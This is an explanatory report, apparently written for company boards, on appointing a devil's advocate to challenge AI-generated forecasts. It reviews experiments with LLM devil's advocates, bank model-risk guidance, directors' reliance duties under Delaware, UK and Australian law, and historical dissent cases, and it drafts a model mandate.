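None of the four versions significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong advice, which is the main thing a board would want a devil's advocate to do. The versions that stayed in the discussion seemed to do somewhat better on this than those that spoke only at the start, but the difference just missed significance (p = 0.063). The only significant gain was in overall accuracy, and the researchers could not firmly attribute it to groups following fewer wrong predictions or to their accepting more correct ones.

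### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

The gain came mainly from defendants of the types the model had been trained on. In those cases, the devil's advocate that always opposed the model raised accuracy by 0.122 units, but with fewer cases to analyse, the result was no longer significant (p = 0.069). For the type missing from the training data, groups with this devil's advocate appeared to follow wrong advice less often, but that difference was not significant either. Each group had only two such defendants, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

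Chiang and colleagues suggest a plausible reason for the weaker result. The software had the defendant's details and the model's prediction, but no information about what the training data covered. It could ask general questions, and in one group the version that spoke only at the start asked whether the model was biased against Black defendants. This was a good guess, but the group had no way to answer because neither the software nor the participants could find out that the model had learned nothing from Black defendants with short criminal records.

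A director who argues against a growth forecast without knowing which takeovers it was based on would have the same difficulty. She can say that the model might not suit this rival, and management can reply that it has worked well before, but the board learns nothing from either statement, even though both are true.

The devil's advocate seems to have helped on familiar cases by making people discuss them more fully. Groups with the version that opposed the model throughout wrote about 200 more words than groups with no advocate. The versions that stayed in the discussion generally asked people to state their assumptions, consider all the facts in the profile and rely on evidence instead of speculation. Sometimes they asked a quiet member for an opinion, which the researchers had not programmed them to do. None of this requires knowing how the model works, which may be why the advocate did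 not help much where the model had a hidden gap.

### The most accurate groups thought they had done worst

After the eight cases, participants rated their own performance. Those whose devil's advocate had opposed the model throughout gave themselves the lowest ratings, at 4.11 out of 5, although their groups had been the most accurate. They also rated the usefulness of their teammates' information lower, at 3.82, compared with 4.41 in the groups without a devil's advocate.

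The researchers guess that constant argument made people uncomfortable. This would fit the earlier experiment with managers, who accepted their group's decision less after organised conflict. Directors who feel a session went badly may therefore have made a better decision than usual, and a chair who judged the role only by their reaction might abolish it.

Some of the annoyance had simpler causes. The software repeated itself and kept asking about facts missing from the profiles. It took time to compose replies, so its messages sometimes arrived after the conversation had moved on. Participants started to mock or ignore it, and one wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own." Another lost patience when the software asked the group to look beyond the record of a man with 19 previous offences.

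Current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes and argue more persuasively. That should help when the advice they challenge is wrong, but it could do more damage than GPT-3.5 did when the advice is right. This experiment cannot show which effect would be larger.

### Opposing the model or opposing the majority

In most earlier experiments, devil's advocates argued against the group's preferred option. Chiang and colleagues compared this approach with arguing against the AI model. Groups whose devil's advocate opposed the model scored an average of 0.042 on the standardised accuracy scale, compared with −0.036 for groups whose devil's advocate opposed the majority. This difference also fell just short of significance (p = 0.064), so the advantage of opposing the model is only suggestive.

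One likely reason is that each case had only two possible answers, so a devil's advocate that opposed the majority ended up defending the model's prediction whenever most of the group had already rejected it. It would then have pushed the group towards the advice it was supposed to help them judge. The researchers offer two other explanations. GPT-3.5 may not have argued well enough to persuade a majority, or the challenge may have lowered people's confidence and made them less willing to talk. Discussions were shorter when the interactive version opposed the majority than when it opposed the model, which supports the last explanation.

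On most boards, a devil's advocate who challenges the AI's analysis will also be challenging the majority. If management recommends a purchase because of an AI forecast and the directors are inclined to approve it, an argument against the forecast also counts against the directors' view. But if the directors distrust the forecast and want to reject the purchase, a devil's advocate who opposes the majority has to defend the forecast. This may help a board that is rejecting good advice, but it doesn't test the analysis.

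### The cost of challenging good advice

A devil's advocate can also persuade people to abandon a correct answer. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, measured this risk with 140 people who worked alone. Participants sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics, a task they got right about 80% of the time without help. They gave an initial answer, received help from AI and then gave a final one. Some used a model that was right 90% of the time and others used one that was right 65% of the time, and the researchers told them which.

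The AI helped in three ways. As a recommender, it gave its own answer and highlighted the words for and against it. As an analyser, it showed evidence for and against each category without recommending one, though it marked two as likely. As a devil's advocate, it highlighted words that counted against the participant's first answer and suggested another category, even when the model's own answer matched the participant's.

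Ma and colleagues concluded that the devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance with either model. People using the weaker model made fewer errors on wrong advice with the devil's advocate than with the recommender. With the stronger model, the devil's advocate had a significant advantage only over the analyser, and people failed to benefit from correct advice more often than with the recommender.

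People never made their most accurate decisions with the devil's advocate. With the 90% model, they did best when the AI just gave its recommendation. With the 65% model, they did best with the analyser, although its lead over the recommender was not statistically significant. People were reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate, however good the model was.

This experiment resembles a board's work less than the reoffending experiment does. Sorting news is easy, participants worked alone, and highlighted words are a crude form of argument. The software also challenged each person's own answer, so it was closer to the version that opposed the majority than to the one that opposed the model. Still, the result gives boards reason to be careful with successful objections. If the forecast is usually right, a devil's advocate who wins every time will make the company miss good deals.

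In the group experiment, three criticisms of the model at the start seemed to make people follow correct advice slightly more, though the increase was not significant and may be due to chance. In the news task, the devil's advocate made people follow correct advice less. If the increase in the group experiment is real, a group that hears a weak objection may work out why it fails and then trust the model more. That would be sensible when the model is right, but when it is wrong, it would be the bolstering that Nemeth warned about.

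### Bringing out what each member knows

Directors may also need help sharing what they know, whether or not AI has made a recommendation. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested AI help with a hidden-profile task, in which members had to pool what they knew, as in the murder mystery. Participants in 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. For each candidate, each member saw four facts that the others also saw and two that nobody else had. Based only on their own information, the three members would each have preferred a different candidate.

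A third of the groups had no AI help. In another third, each member had an AI facilitator whose messages only that person could see. In the rest, the members of each group shared one facilitator that wrote to everybody. After each participant's message, GPT-5 scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt someone who had been quiet, or play devil's advocate by suggesting an alternative when the group was agreeing too quickly. If the highest score passed a threshold, GPT-5 wrote that message. It did not have the candidates' ratings, so it could not identify the best candidate.

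Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) agreed unanimously on the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) with either kind of facilitator. This effect is much larger than any in the reoffending experiment, and the statistical evidence for it is stronger (p = 0.009 with the two kinds of facilitator combined).

Córdova and colleagues tested devil's advocacy together with summaries and prompts to quiet members, so the share of that gain due to each is unknown. Nearly every participant in the facilitated groups received a summary, and most also received a devil's advocate message. Prompts to quiet members reached about a quarter of participants with private facilitators and three-fifths of those with a shared one. Summaries alone might account for most of the gain, since they help people keep track of thirty facts about three candidates.

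Groups with a shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 of the six facts about the best candidate that only one member held, compared with 1.7 for groups without help. Those with private facilitators revealed 1.9, not significantly more than the groups without help, yet they chose correctly just as often. They wasted less time repeating facts everyone already had.

The scoring may also have inflated the effect a little. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously. A group that voted two to one for the best candidate would have counted as a failure, although a board that decides by majority would have made the right choice. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from members agreeing more often rather than judging the candidates better.

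The groups in this task had no AI recommendation to challenge. The task is still relevant to a board with an AI forecast, because the forecast cannot reflect a fact that only one director knows and nobody entered in the data.

### When the dissenter has less power

The groups described so far consisted of equals. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the pressure on a junior person among seniors. They put 96 people in South Korea into groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could decide whether the junior got a bonus. The groups chose someone to promote to team leader, or a contractor to hire. The researchers gave the seniors reasons to prefer a safe option and the junior reasons to prefer a bolder one.

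Every group completed one task without AI and another with one of two forms of help from GPT-4o. In half the groups, the AI generated its own counterarguments at regular intervals. In the other half, the junior could also send it private messages, which the AI reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel and could not tell the junior's points from the AI's.

The private channel made juniors feel less safe, contrary to what the researchers expected. Juniors rated their psychological safety, meaning how free they felt to disagree, at 3.17 out of 7 with the channel and 4.25 without AI. They also felt more marginalised and less satisfied, even though they typed somewhat more. In interviews, seniors admitted to dismissing points because they came from AI, and juniors noticed that their own ideas had been ignored. The delay was another problem, since a junior might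 have to wait eight messages for the software to post.

This outcome fits Nemeth's work on authentic dissent. The junior sincerely held the opposing view, at least within the role, but the software made it look like a routine objection from a machine. The seniors said they ignored the messages because no person had written them, so a human devil's advocate who passed on a colleague's doubts might have more success. But if the directors think she is only doing her job, they could discount a colleague's serious concern along with her other objections.

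Juniors were happier when the AI produced only its own counterarguments, rating the overall experience 4.92, compared with 3.79 without AI. They also felt less marginalised, although their sense of safety hardly changed. One said that when the software objected too, they no longer felt like the only one who stood out. An assigned devil's advocate on a board might similarly make it easier for a new director to disagree with the chief executive.

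However, across the whole experiment about 80% of final decisions went the way the seniors wanted. Neither task had a correct answer, so Lee and colleagues could not say whether the groups decided better or worse. Juniors who had an AI ally reported a better discussion but usually did not get a different result. A devil's advocate on a board could likewise leave doubters feeling that someone has spoken for them while the deal goes through unexamined. Each version of the experiment had only about a dozen juniors, so the exact ratings are less certain than the general pattern.

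### Managers and human devil's advocates

In *Beyond the Recommender*, Liu, Manson and colleagues (2026) designed a comparison for complex managerial decisions between AI that recommends an option and AI that questions assumptions and points out weaknesses. They predict that the second kind will improve decisions by making people think through more of the information, but will also require more mental effort. The news experiment partly supports the prediction about effort, since people with the stronger model found the devil's advocate more demanding than the analyser. It gives much less support to the prediction of better decisions.

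None of the experiments described here put a human devil's advocate in a group with AI advice, and none used a sitting board. A human advocate could do better or worse than the software. Participants could laugh at GPT-3.5 without consequences, but directors will find it harder to ignore a colleague who has spent a week on the papers. But she also has to work with them afterwards. In the reoffending experiment, people thought less of one another after arguing with a machine, and on a board some of that irritation would probably fall on the advocate.

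A director assigned as devil's advocate could also ask the finance team before the meeting which takeovers the forecast was based on. The software had only the defendant's profile and the model's prediction, and could not question the researchers who had trained the model. For the two unfamiliar defendants in each set of eight, knowing which cases the prediction was based on would probably have helped the groups more than another 200 words of discussion.

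## Deciding when to use the role and writing its mandate

The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which publishes the governance code for listed companies, suggests a devil's advocate as one of several safeguards against distorted judgement in significant decisions. Its *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024, last updated in April 2026) also suggests commissioning an independent report, taking expert advice, setting up a sub-committee or holding extra meetings. The guidance is not mandatory, and its paragraph on these safeguards does not advise boards on how to choose between them.

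If the board's only doubt about the garden-centre forecast is whether the model can handle online sales, an independent statistician will probably settle it better than a director could. A devil's advocate is more useful when the problem could be anywhere in the case, or when nobody has doubts and the chair finds that suspicious.

### Which decisions call for a devil's advocate

Practitioners disagree about how often to use the role. In Corporate Board Member's *Should Boards Use The 'Devil's Advocate' Strategy?*, Paul DeNicola of PwC favours rotating the role and tying it to particular discussions, such as a major change of strategy or a controversial investment. He argues that a formal assignment gives someone licence to look for risks. Rich Fields, who advises boards at Russell Reynolds Associates, thinks most decisions need no appointee and that the chair can instead ask whether anyone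 has a question or a view the board has not yet heard.

Neither DeNicola nor Fields wants a devil's advocate for every item, and both would prefer a board whose directors disagree without prompting. Their advice differs most for a large decision that nobody opposes. Fields's question takes a minute and works well when a director already has a doubt and needs an opening to raise it. It also brings out sincere dissent, which Nemeth found more effective than assigned dissent. But if every director likes the garden-centre deal, the question will probably get no answer, and the chair will learn only that nobody has prepared an objection.

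A chair could combine the two approaches by phoning each director when the proposal first appears, asking Fields's question in private, and appointing a devil's advocate if nobody has a serious doubt. This has to happen early, because groups look for evidence more one-sidedly once they reach a preliminary decision.

A board could decide when to assign a devil's advocate by asking how large the commitment is, how hard it would be to undo, and how much the case for it depends on AI-generated analysis. No experiment has tested where to set thresholds for these criteria, so each board must judge for itself.

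Size should mean the total amount that depends on the same analysis, even if the board approves it in pieces. Suppose a model ranks the chain's shops by how much a refit would raise sales, and management asks separately for £2 million to refit each of the top twenty. Each request looks routine, but an error in the ranking could affect all £40 million. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* similarly advises banks to assess risk across their models as well as one by one, because several models may rely on the same data or assumptions.

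Reversibility matters because a board has less need to argue about something it can try at little expense. If the chain is considering letting AI set plant prices, it can test this in two shops for a season and learn more than it would from debate. It can't test a takeover forecast the same way, because buying a fifth of a rival wouldn't show how the full takeover would go.

The simplest way to judge how much a recommendation depends on AI is to cover up every AI-generated figure in the paper and see whether the recommendation still makes sense. Without the 11% growth forecast, the case for paying £60 million no longer holds. If AI only tidied the wording of a surveyor's report, removing its contribution changes very little. Directors can do this only if they know which parts AI produced, so the chair should ask management to mark them. The FRC suggests that papers for significant decisions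 describe how management developed and challenged the proposal, and that description would be a natural place to identify the AI-generated parts.

A simple rule would be to appoint a devil's advocate when the answer to all three questions is yes, and to rely on Fields's open question otherwise. For the garden-centre chain, the rule might work like this:

| Decision | Large? | Hard to undo? | Depends on AI? | Devil's advocate? |
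| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy the rival for £60 million | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refit twenty shops from one model's ranking | Yes, in total | Yes | Yes | Yes, once for the whole programme |
| Let AI set prices in every shop | Yes | No | Yes | No, test it in two shops |
| Sell the head office on a surveyor's valuation | Yes | Yes | No | No, get a second valuation |
| Lease vans with a one-year break clause | No | No | No | No |

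The rule will miss some cases. The FRC's list of risk factors for poor decisions includes a dominant personality on the board, a weak ability to test assumptions, and a management team that brings matters for sign-off rather than debate. A chair who recognises these should lean towards appointing an advocate even when one answer is doubtful. Such a board may also be the most likely to ignore her, which is a good reason to put her powers in writing.

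### What the mandate should settle

The mandate sets out in writing what the devil's advocate must do, may demand and may not do. Without one, the garden-centre director knows only that she should argue against the deal, and management can decide how much to help her.

The mandate's first clause should specify whether she is to attack the AI-generated forecast, management's use of it, or both. Either can be wrong when the other is right. The 11% figure might be sound but the price too high, because management has added savings that were not in the model's estimate. Or the price might be fair for a business growing at 11%, when this one will grow at 4%. For most large decisions the mandate should cover both, and it should name the forecast instead of telling her to oppose "the majority view", an instruction that seemed to work slightly less well in the reoffending experiment.

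She also needs access to the model's documentation and to the people who ran it. At a minimum, she should see the cases the model learned from, the instructions and data that management gave it, and any earlier versions of the forecast, and she should meet the analyst who produced them. Such meetings are not unusual. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, lists board members' meetings with lower-level executives among the observed good practices in its *Draft guide on governance and risk culture* (2024). If the forecast came from a supplier that will not disclose how its model works, she should report the refusal to the board as one of her objections.

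Economic theory gives a reason to write this access down rather than rely on management to volunteer it. Ferreira and Li (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, model a chief executive who finds a possible deal and has to assess it. She can ask the board for help if the deal is hard to assess, but asking makes her look less able, so the board is more likely to replace her. In the model, shareholders do best with a somewhat lenient board, because a chief executive who fears for her job will keep problems to herself.

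She can now ask AI instead, in private and at almost no cost. In the model, she can assess half of all deals correctly on her own. If AI could solve 60% of the rest, the share of deals for which she needed the board would fall from 50% to 20%. Ferreira and Li show that shareholders would respond by choosing an even more lenient board so that she keeps talking to it, and that this board would monitor her less and replace her less often. Directors' own use of AI partly offsets this effect, but reverses it only if AI improves their skills considerably more than hers.

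This mathematical argument uses no data from real boards, and it treats the board as a single person, so it cannot include a devil's advocate. Still, it describes a plausible problem. Before a board paper reaches the directors, the chief executive may have put her worst doubts to an AI model, received a reassuring answer and left the exchange out of the paper. The devil's advocate should therefore ask what questions management put to the model, as well as what the model finally answered.

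The same theory gives her a reason for restraint. If her objections make executives look foolish in front of the people who can dismiss them, they may tell the board less next time. The mandate can reduce this risk by limiting her criticism to the analysis rather than individuals. It should also bar her from contacting the seller and from putting confidential papers into any AI tool the company has not approved.

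The next clause of the mandate sets how much time the devil's advocate has, and boards can easily allow too little. The garden-centre chair gave the advocate two weeks' notice. If management takes two working days to hand over the documents, and the objections are due five working days before the meeting, she has three working days to study a five-year forecast. Three weeks' notice would give her eight. The five-day deadline matches the ECB's example of good practice for circulating board papers, and it lets her colleagues read the objections alongside the proposal. If management hands over the documents late, the chair should postpone the decision, because otherwise management's easiest way to defeat her would be to delay.

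A small budget can pay for expertise she lacks. For example, an outside analyst might rerun the forecast without the chain's three best takeovers, to see how much the 11% depends on them. If the analyst charged £10,000, that would be a small expense on a £60 million purchase.

The mandate should also give the devil's advocate a right to written answers. A chief executive who knows the business well can usually deal with an awkward question in the meeting, and directors soon forget exactly what he said. A written reply gives them something to check. It may also reduce the bolstering that Nemeth warned about, because a weak answer is easier to notice on paper. In return, the devil's advocate should limit herself to about five objections, because management could answer thirty without dealing properly with the one that matters.

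The mandate should allow the devil's advocate to propose an alternative but not require it. If the mandate requires one, the job turns into dialectical inquiry, and she may drop a serious objection because she has no better plan to offer. If it forbids one, the board may lose a good idea. Management should still do most of the work on alternatives, because it has the staff and the AI model that she lacks. In Corporate Board Member's *Duty Of Care Now Requires AI Literacy, Says Veteran Director Cheemin Bo-Linn*, Bo-Linn advises boards that receive "Strategy A" to ask what B and C were and what the data showed about them.

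The devil's advocate should keep her vote and use it as she thinks right. A mandate that obliged her to vote no would conflict with her duty to exercise independent judgement, and one that took her vote away would leave the board without one director's vote on its most important decisions. She may argue hard against a purchase and then vote for it at the same meeting. Her colleagues should expect this from the start, or they may think she has changed her mind or was insincere.

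Finally, the mandate should say when the role ends, which would naturally be when the board votes or the proposal is withdrawn. An open-ended appointment risks making her what DeNicola calls a chronic dissenter, and she will need a normal working relationship with management when the board oversees the takeover. If management returns a year later for another £10 million, the board can make a new appointment.

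### A model mandate

For the garden-centre purchase, the mandate might read:

> The board appoints Director A as devil's advocate for the purchase of Company B. She will argue against the AI-generated sales forecast and against management's use of it, whatever her own opinion. Within two working days, management will give her the model's documentation, its instructions and input data, all earlier versions of the forecast, and a meeting with the staff who ran it. She may spend up to £10,000 on outside help. If this material is late, the chair will postpone the decision. Five working days before the meeting, she will send the board up to five objections. Management will answer each in writing two days before the vote. She may suggest an alternative but need not. She may not contact the seller or criticise individuals. She will vote as she thinks right, and every other director must still assess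 the proposal independently. Her role ends when the board decides or management withdraws the proposal.

The chair should read the mandate aloud when making the appointment and explain why this decision needs a devil's advocate. Corporate Board Member recommends telling the whole board the reason, so that directors see the role as a shared test of the proposal rather than one colleague's obstruction.

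### Effective challenge in bank supervision

Bank supervisors have spent years on a closely related problem, because banks use models to set prices, approve loans and estimate losses. They want models to face "effective challenge", meaning critical review by informed people who can get the model changed. Under the American guidance of 2011, reviewers needed the competence to understand the model, incentives to criticise it, and enough influence for the bank to act on their findings. The Federal Reserve's current text keeps the idea but describes the conditions as expertise, independence, and organisational standing and influence.

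A board can use these conditions to check its mandate. The garden-centre director has influence because she has a vote on the board. She is reasonably independent, since she did not help build the forecast, although she likes the deal and may want the chair's support for another term. The older term, "incentives", describes that last problem better than "independence" does, because someone can be formally independent and still have good reasons to keep quiet. She is weakest on expertise and may never have examined a forecasting model, which makes the clauses on access and outside help especially important.

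The comparison is limited because effective challenge is a continuing job for specialists, from a model's development through its everyday use, while a devil's advocate works on one decision for a few weeks. A bank that substituted a devil's advocate for model validation would be making a serious mistake.

On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 US guidance on model risk management, so advice that relies on the Federal Reserve's old letter, SR 11-7, is out of date. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it.

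The new guidance does not cover generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), both of which the agencies describe as novel and rapidly evolving. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* notes that it does cover other AI models. If a bank were buying the garden centres, a single board paper could easily contain both a growth figure of 11%, calculated by a machine-learning model from past takeovers, and a chatbot's summary of the deal. The guidance would probably cover the machine-learning model but would not cover the chatbot's summary.

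Banks still need controls on their use of generative AI despite this exclusion. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that existing risk-management expectations still apply. The agencies also plan to ask banks and others for information about AI, but had not done so when CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) came out in July.

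British bank supervisors set a wider scope. The Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. It makes the board responsible for the bank's framework for managing model risk and for deciding how much model risk to accept. Its definition of a model includes systems with qualitative outputs, so it could cover some generative AI. The regulator expects banks to challenge important models but does not require a devil's advocate on the board.

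In the euro area, the ECB's draft guide describes constructive challenge as "asking the right question at the right time with the right intent". In it, the ECB expects banks to let directors express and discuss dissenting views, and to record those views. The chapter on how boards work does not mention a devil's advocate. The closest practice it describes is assigning particular subjects to individual non-executive directors before a meeting to help the discussion, but those directors have no duty to oppose.

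The draft will never become final. The ECB (2026) announced in June that a report on good practices, due to be published in the first quarter of 2027, would replace it. A euro-area bank can still borrow ideas from the draft, but it should not present them to its board as current requirements.

The European Banking Authority has now published the revised guidelines on internal governance that the ECB wanted to wait for. According to A&O Shearman's *European Banking Authority Publishes Final Revised Guidelines On Internal Governance* (2026), they require written statements of individual duties for certain managers and holders of key functions. A non-executive director's temporary role as devil's advocate would probably fall outside that requirement, so her mandate would have to be a separate document.

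Supervisors may also check whether challenge happens in practice. Allen & Overy's *Culture matters* (2023) reports that the ECB occasionally observes board meetings, partly to see whether the chair or chief executive dominates, and that it had often found constructive challenge lacking. A well-written mandate is unlikely to satisfy such an observer if nobody challenges anything in the meeting.

### What the law lets directors rely on

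Directors cannot check everything themselves, so company law allows them to rely on other people's work. The limits vary by country, and legislators wrote most of these rules with human advisers in mind.

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Section 141(e) of the state's corporation law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on reports from the company's officers, employees or board committees. It also protects reliance on "any other person" if the directors reasonably believe the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence and the company selected the person with reasonable care.

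An AI model is not an officer or an employee, and it is hard to see how it could be a "person" under this rule. Much therefore depends on who presents its work. If the finance director submits the 11% forecast and takes responsibility for it, the board can argue that it relied on an officer's report, even though a model did the calculations. A director who privately asks a chatbot about the deal cannot make that argument. Courts do not appear to have settled whether AI output counts as protected advice, so a board would be unwise to assume that it does.

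Even a human report protects directors only if they rely on it in good faith and with some care. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that Trans Union's directors had been grossly negligent in approving the company's sale for $55 a share, and that section 141(e) did not protect them. They had approved the sale in about two hours, after a twenty-minute oral presentation by the chief executive. The finance chief told them that $55 was at the low end of a fair range, but his study had only examined whether the company's cash flow could pay for a buyout at such a price. None of the directors asked him about it.

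An AI forecast can raise a similar problem. A model may have produced the 11% to rank possible targets, and management may then have used it to justify a price. The devil's advocate could find this out by asking the analyst one question, which the mandate gives them the right to do. Most Delaware companies now protect their directors from paying damages for this kind of carelessness, so directors face less financial risk than in 1985, but the court's standard for informed reliance still applies.

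The UK has no equivalent to section 141(e). The Companies Act 2006 requires each director to exercise independent judgement (section 173) and reasonable care, skill and diligence (section 174). Directors may take advice and delegate work, but the High Court held, in a case that followed the collapse of Barings Bank, that they must still supervise what they delegate. Under section 1157, a court may excuse a director who acted honestly and reasonably, but it does not have to, so directors cannot count on this when they vote.

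Australian law comes closest to describing what a board should do with AI-generated analysis. Under section 189 of the Corporations Act 2001, courts presume that a director's reliance on information from a competent employee, a professional adviser or expert, or another director acting within their authority was reasonable. The presumption applies only if the director relied on the information in good faith and after independently assessing it. As in Delaware, an AI model does not fit easily into the list, but an employee who prepared a report with its help probably does.

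In the 2011 Centro case, an Australian court showed what an independent assessment requires. The directors of a shopping-centre group had approved accounts that classed more than A$1 billion of short-term debt as long-term. They had relied on management and the auditors, who had also missed the error. The judge found that the directors had breached their duties, because they should have read the accounts carefully and could have spotted the mistake from what they already knew about the company's debts.

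Appointing one challenger does not relieve the other directors, because each owes the duties personally. Delaware's list of those on whom directors may rely includes board committees but does not specifically mention a colleague who has agreed to argue one side. Australia's list includes other directors, but anyone relying on them must still make an independent assessment. The ECB's draft also emphasises the board's collective responsibility, even where individual members have their own tasks.

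Relying on the devil's advocate would also be a practical mistake. Her job is to find the best objections she can in a few weeks, and the forecast may still be unsound even if she finds no fatal one. If the former plant retailer on the chain's board knows that online customers rarely stay after a takeover, she has to raise it herself, even if the devil's advocate has already used up her five objections.

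## Choosing the holder and rotating the role

Under the model mandate, the garden-centre director's role as devil's advocate ends when the board votes. If management brings another large proposal that depends on an AI forecast a few months later, the chair will have to decide whether to ask her again or choose someone else.

### The arguments for and against rotation

Corporate Board Member recommends rotation, mainly so that nobody becomes known as the contrarian. Colleagues who can predict a director's objection have less reason to listen to it. Rotation also brings different expertise to the task. A director with a property background might question the value of the rival's sites, while a former retailer might doubt that its customers will stay.

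AI-generated analysis adds another reason to rotate the role. A director who has spent three weeks finding out which takeovers a forecasting model was trained on will probably read the next forecast more critically, even when it's a colleague's turn to object. If the same director always does this work, the others never get the practice, which many of them could use. In *The AI-Enabled Board*, Prince quotes the head of Deloitte's AI institute as saying that 79% of board members report limited or no AI knowledge.

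The main argument against rotation is that the board loses skill at each handover. By the end of her turn, the garden-centre director knows which analyst to ask and which earlier version of the forecast to request, but her successor has to learn both from the beginning.

A strict rota also assigns the role without regard to the importance of the decision. If two of the seven eligible directors are poor questioners, there is a 29% chance that one of them will hold the role for the year's most important decision. Directors may also come to treat their turn as a formality. A director who has the role only because it is her month may submit five mild objections and wait for the vote, while her colleagues feel no need to raise doubts until their own turns.

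None of the experiments described here compared a rotating devil's advocate with a fixed one, and the practitioners who recommend rotation give reasons but no data. The nearest evidence is the 1989 experiment in which managers made better decisions as they repeated the process. Whole groups got the practice in that experiment, so it doesn't clearly favour a permanent holder. A board that rotates the role keeps most of the same members and may benefit from practice too.

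Two well-documented cases show what can happen to permanent dissenters. Both ended badly, though neither supports rotation as strongly as it first appears to.

### George Ball and the Vietnam War

George Ball, the second-ranking official in the US State Department under President Lyndon Johnson, opposed escalating the war in Vietnam. James Thomson, who had watched the policy develop as an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House, made Ball the main example of what he called the "domestication of dissenters" in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968). In Thomson's account, once Ball began to express doubts, the others encouraged him to become their in-house devil's advocate. The escalation continued while they periodically asked him to speak, which let him feel that he had fought for the right side and reassured the others that they had heard it.

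Thomson also described an "effectiveness" trap, in which officials keep quiet on one issue to preserve their influence for the next. A non-executive director who hopes for another term has a similar reason to withhold objections. Rotation may help a little, because colleagues are less likely to hold an objection against her when it was her turn to make one.

*George Ball -- Interview I* (Ball, 1971), recorded for Johnson's presidential library, gives a more favourable account. In the autumn of 1964 Ball spent his nights dictating a memorandum of about 75 pages that challenged every assumption of the policy. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, was horrified that anyone had put such things on paper. From early 1965 Ball wrote to Johnson every few weeks, and Johnson read the memoranda closely enough to dispute points by page number. In a July 1965 memorandum quoted by ADST, an American archive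 of diplomats' oral histories, Ball told Johnson that the South Vietnamese were losing and that no number of American troops could guarantee victory.

Two or three times, Johnson agreed with Ball and rejected a proposed escalation, but approved it a couple of weeks later as pressure built. Ball believed he had slowed the process. Thomson acknowledged that matters might have got worse faster without Ball.

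Johnson used to call Ball "my devil's advocate", but Ball objected to the label because he believed every word he wrote. He thought the White House had spread the idea that he was merely presenting the opposing case, after a newspaper column revealed that his first memorandum existed. Because Ball was an authentic dissenter, his case is weak evidence about people assigned to the role. It's better evidence of how the label can affect a sincere objection, and it fits Nemeth's finding that groups respond differently to someone they think is playing a part. If the former online retailer on the garden-centre board keeps opposing acquisitions, the chair should avoid calling her "our devil's advocate", even affectionately.

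Neither man is a fully reliable witness, because Ball was describing his own importance and Thomson was guessing at Ball's feelings. But they agree that Ball repeatedly argued the same case without reversing the policy.

Rotation would probably not have reversed it either. Ball recalled that he was alone in Johnson's top councils as late as February 1965, so the next holder would have been a supporter of the war, arguing a case he didn't believe. McNamara also routinely answered Ball by asking what he proposed instead. Ball's answer, to cut American losses and leave, was unacceptable at the time. A new holder would have faced the same question, which let McNamara avoid showing that his own plan would work.

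### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Israeli military intelligence has a permanent devil's advocate unit, which it set up after failing to foresee the attack by Egypt and Syria in 1973. On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked southern Israel from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. Four times in the preceding weeks, the head of the unit had challenged the prevailing view that Hamas wanted quiet, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*.

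He did so in two notes, on 21 and 26 September, sent to decision-makers across the army and government. He repeated the argument in a speech at an annual intelligence assessment on 26 September and in a debate before the head of military intelligence the next day. He expected Hamas to start a confrontation soon, partly because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations.

He gave this account in a letter that December, after the attack. The warning, as the newspaper quotes it, also gave no date and did not describe an invasion on the scale of 7 October. It still directly challenged the assumption that turned out to be wrong, and it reached the people who needed to hear it.

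The unit had become weak by then. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, report that it consisted of one civilian and a few reservists. Bar (2024), in *7 October*, adds that it had fewer officers than before and a lower-ranking commander, and judges that it had lost its relevance. A permanent role risks this kind of decline because an organisation can keep the role while cutting its staff and status. A director who holds the role in rotation keeps her vote and her seat, but a chair could similarly weaken the role by always finding a reason to give it to the newest member.

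Hanauer and Connell doubt that a larger unit would have persuaded anyone. Senior officers also dismissed junior analysts and the sentries who watched the border, and one commander threatened a sentry with a court martial for continuing to talk about what she had seen. The sentries' job was to observe and report, so a permanent dissenter's reputation cannot explain why officers ignored them. No senior commander is known to have requested a sceptical review of the Gaza intelligence until the morning of the attack.

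For a board, the case better supports requiring management to respond than replacing the person who objects. The unit's head could write to everyone, but nobody had to answer him. The garden-centre mandate requires written answers, which wouldn't guarantee a change of mind but would make a warning harder to ignore.

The Israeli army has since tried to get more of its people to question assumptions. Ynet's *Three years after Oct. 7, IDF changes as Hamas, Hezbollah endure* summarises the army's own account, in which military intelligence now examines its assumptions daily and gives minority assessments more prominence. It's too early to know whether these changes work. Rotating the devil's advocate role among board members has a similar aim.

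### Who or what should hold the role

Instead of rotating the role among directors, a board could give it to a director with AI expertise, pay an outside adviser or use software.

| Holder | Main strength | Main weakness | Best use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
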